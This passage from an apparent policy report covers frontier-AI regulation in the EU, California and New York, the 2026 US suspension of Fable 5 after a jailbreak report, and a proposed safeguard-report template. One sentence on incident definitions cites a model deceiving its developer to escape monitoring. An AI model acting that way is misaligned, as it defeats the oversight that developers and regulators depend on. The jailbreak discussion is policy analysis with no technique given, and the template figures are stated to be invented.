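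The regulators' own resources are modest. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had expected 5 to 15 developers to fall under these rules. If 15 developers each sent two 300-page reports a year, the reading would still be manageable:

- 15 developers × 2 reports × 300 pages = 9,000 pages a year
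- 9,000 pages ÷ 36 people = 250 pages each

Checking whether the reports are true would take far longer. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A developer can help by supplying its test questions and settings in a form that lets officials rerun the tests.

Even honest reports may be hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that each company decides for itself what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices, which companies would have to disclose but would remain free to make. This would take little effort and would help regulators, who need to know whether two companies that report "no universal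 jailbreak" define the term in the same way.

### California's rule on false statements

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and both impose their fuller duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

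In California, a large developer must publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information is enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The developer also sends the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The EU's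 maximum penalty for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

The exception protects a company that tested carefully and turned out to be wrong, but it offers less protection to one that keeps repeating an old claim. "Nobody has found a universal jailbreak" may be true on launch day and misleading a week later, so the company should date the claim and publish any new result. The rule doesn't cover every exaggeration about a safeguard. A developer that understated how often its safeguard blocks harmless homework questions wouldn't breach the rule, because those mistakes have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

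### What counts as an incident

California's incident reports give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The list doesn't include which safeguard failed, so a developer that wants the report to be useful should add it.

California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a hosted model and uses it to steal patient records from a hospital in Lyon. Nobody gets hurt, and the developer finds out on March 3, 2027. Under the EU code, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report would be due by March 8. California and New York would probably require no report, because the harm falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Both states do cover some incidents without such losses. One example is a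 model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but this counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody misuses wouldn't normally count as an incident under any of these rules. In Europe the developer might have to update its Model Report, but the code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for that. A regulator that wants to hear about serious jailbreaks the same day has to ask the developer for a separate promise.

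### What New York will add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the final text of the state's law, requires each large developer to give the state a first, second and third person to call. A developer that removes confidential details from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so companies have less reason to be vague in them.

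New York has a false-statement rule like California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Act also means that a developer needs to compare its model both with other models and with what people can do without any of them. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a public website, but not a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer. This prevents companies from using one another's models as an excuse.

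### The executive order of June 2

The US has no general law for approving AI models before release. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) instead directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days, or by August 1. Developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a label for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests, so developers can't work out the answer themselves.

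If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The government and the developer then choose the partners together. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

The order concerns what a model can do and contains almost nothing on how well its safeguards work. It doesn't require developers to report jailbreaks, and it sets no standard for withdrawing a model after release. Fable 5 came out a week after the president signed the order, when the agencies had barely started work on the scheme.

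### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Within three days, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers that a jailbroken Fable 5 had found software flaws and written code demonstrating one attack. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud supplier and an investor in the company, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

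This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's other models kept working, but a business that had built Fable 5 into its software had to find every call to the model and decide what to use instead.

The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile groups could jailbreak the models to get past their protections against malicious use, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The public knows little more about the administration's reasoning. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

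Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and harmless. It essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known ones that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people for such a reason, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would practically stop the release of new models.

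That first statement didn't mention the code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic disclosed it on June 30, along with the finding that every other model it had tried could write the same code. If that finding is right, the omission made no difference to the danger. But an official who had read Amazon's report and then Anthropic's statement could reasonably have wondered what else the company had left out. A developer that is still investigating should list everything the report alleges, including the parts it expects to disprove.

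Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He also thought the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

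David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded there was some truth in the warning. His complaint helps explain the government's reaction. Officials had heard for two months how dangerous this kind of model was, then learned that someone had got past the public version's safeguards three days after its launch. They couldn't know immediately whether the same technique would give access to something worse.

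The experts' criticism is still persuasive on the main point, because a few days of tests on other models could have answered that question, but the order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its stricter classifier. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

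The company also agreed to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. These new commitments fill some of the gaps in the executive order. But as Bove points out, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors wouldn't like a company whose main product the government might switch off at any time. Its willingness to make the commitments therefore isn't evidence that the jailbreak was serious.

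### Which failure justifies withdrawal?

Anthropic warned at launch that its safeguards would sometimes fail. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and probably a universal one eventually. When somebody found a narrow one, Anthropic considered this normal, but the government considered it a reason to cut off every foreign user. The warning was honest, but the two sides still hadn't agreed on which failures they could tolerate.

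Anthropic later acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". Its proposed severity scale would give both sides a way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic also promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the worst kind, such as one that criminals were using to devastate banks or power grids. Neither the proposal nor the June commitments set a level at which the company would withdraw a model or the government would order it to, so another jailbreak could cause the same dispute.

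Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Until such a law exists, a developer and a security agency can at least agree in writing on examples of which jailbreaks are tolerable. The agency is unlikely to give up its power to act on something unexpected, and it may have secret intelligence that it can't share with the developer. But if it restricts a model over a kind of jailbreak it had agreed to tolerate, it would have to explain, at least internally, why this case is different.

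### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only partners approved by the government could use GPT-5.6 Sol for now. There were roughly 20 partners, and OpenAI didn't name them.

OpenAI considered Sol better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and placed it below the company's own risk threshold. It admitted there could be unforeseen dangers, especially if people combined the model with other tools. It accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

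This was much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, because nobody had yet built a business on Sol. It also gave officials time to examine the model before criminals could try to jailbreak it. A government that wants to restrict a model should do so before launch if it can.

However, the arrangement was no clearer about what would end the restriction. OpenAI expected wider access "in the coming weeks", but that forecast was not a condition anyone could check. Because of the secrecy, a company outside the group also could not find out whether the government had considered it too risky, favoured a competitor, or never heard of it. With an agreed test result for ending the restriction, OpenAI would have known what to fix, and everyone else would have known how long they might have to wait.

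### A template for a safeguard report

A developer can put its evidence and the agreed trigger for withdrawal into one short document and attach the full test records. The table shows how the developer of Example 4, the invented model in the public notice, might describe its safeguards against hacking. All the figures are invented.

| Part | What it should establish | Entry for Example 4, December 1, 2026 |
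|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the safeguards do, and for which users | Ordinary users can't reliably get more help with breaking into computers than they could from a model they can download. We don't claim that no jailbreak exists. |
| Evidence | Who tested, with what access, and what they found | Our staff made 1,000 attempts in November and 12 worked. If the attempts were independent, the true rate is probably between 6 and 21 in 1,000. Two outside teams worked for 300 hours, saw our written rules and the classifiers' decisions, and stopped when their budget ran out. They found one jailbreak, which worked on 7 of 40 tasks. After our repair it worked on none, but a success rate of up to about 7% would still fit that result. |
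| Known gaps | What nobody has tested or can measure | We tested only in English, French and Mandarin. We didn't test attacks that spread their requests over many accounts. We don't know what share of real misuse we catch. |
| Baseline | What an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed | On 100 hacking tasks, Example 4 without safeguards solved 62. The best downloadable model solved 41. There were 24 tasks that only Example 4 solved. Skilled people using ordinary security tools and a search engine, but no AI model, solved 18. |
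| Agreed trigger for action | Which failure leads to which response | If a jailbreak solves any of the 24 tasks, we tell you within 24 hours. If it solves five or more, we block all cybersecurity requests within four hours. If the block fails, or someone is using the jailbreak to attack critical infrastructure, we suspend the model. |
| Plan for withdrawal | Who acts, what customers lose, and how the model returns | Our head of safeguards or her deputy can order a block or suspension at any hour. During a suspension, requests go to Example 3. We don't record nationality, so an order to exclude foreigners would force us to cut off everyone. We restore access once the jailbreak fails on all 24 tasks in a test that your staff can repeat. |
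| Contact and changes | Who answers questions, and when the regulator hears of changes | We give three names with telephone numbers. We report changes to the classifiers' rules or the fallback model five working days ahead, or the same day in an emergency. |

The sentence about nationality is easy to write. If the Commerce Department had read one like it before June 12, it would at least have known that an order aimed at foreigners would also shut out Americans.

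The choice of five tasks is a matter of judgement, and a cautious regulator might insist on one. It matters more that the developer and the regulator agree on the number before a jailbreak turns up. After that, the developer has a reason to call the jailbreak minor, and an official who might be blamed for an attack has a reason to call it serious.

This kind of trigger would have given the two sides something specific to check after the Amazon report. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the technique enabled only what other models could also do, so using it would not have solved any of the tasks that only Fable 5 could solve. In that case, the company would have repaired the safeguard without withdrawing the model. Officials who doubted the comparison could have run the tasks themselves over the weekend.

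A fixed set of tasks can't cover a danger nobody thought to test for, so the template also has a trigger for real attacks. The tasks also go out of date. Suppose a new downloadable model solves 20 of the 24 tasks that only Example 4 could solve in December. Only four would remain, so no jailbreak could solve the five needed to set off a block. The developer and the regulator would then have to write harder tasks, or consider whether the restriction still prevents enough harm to be worth keeping.
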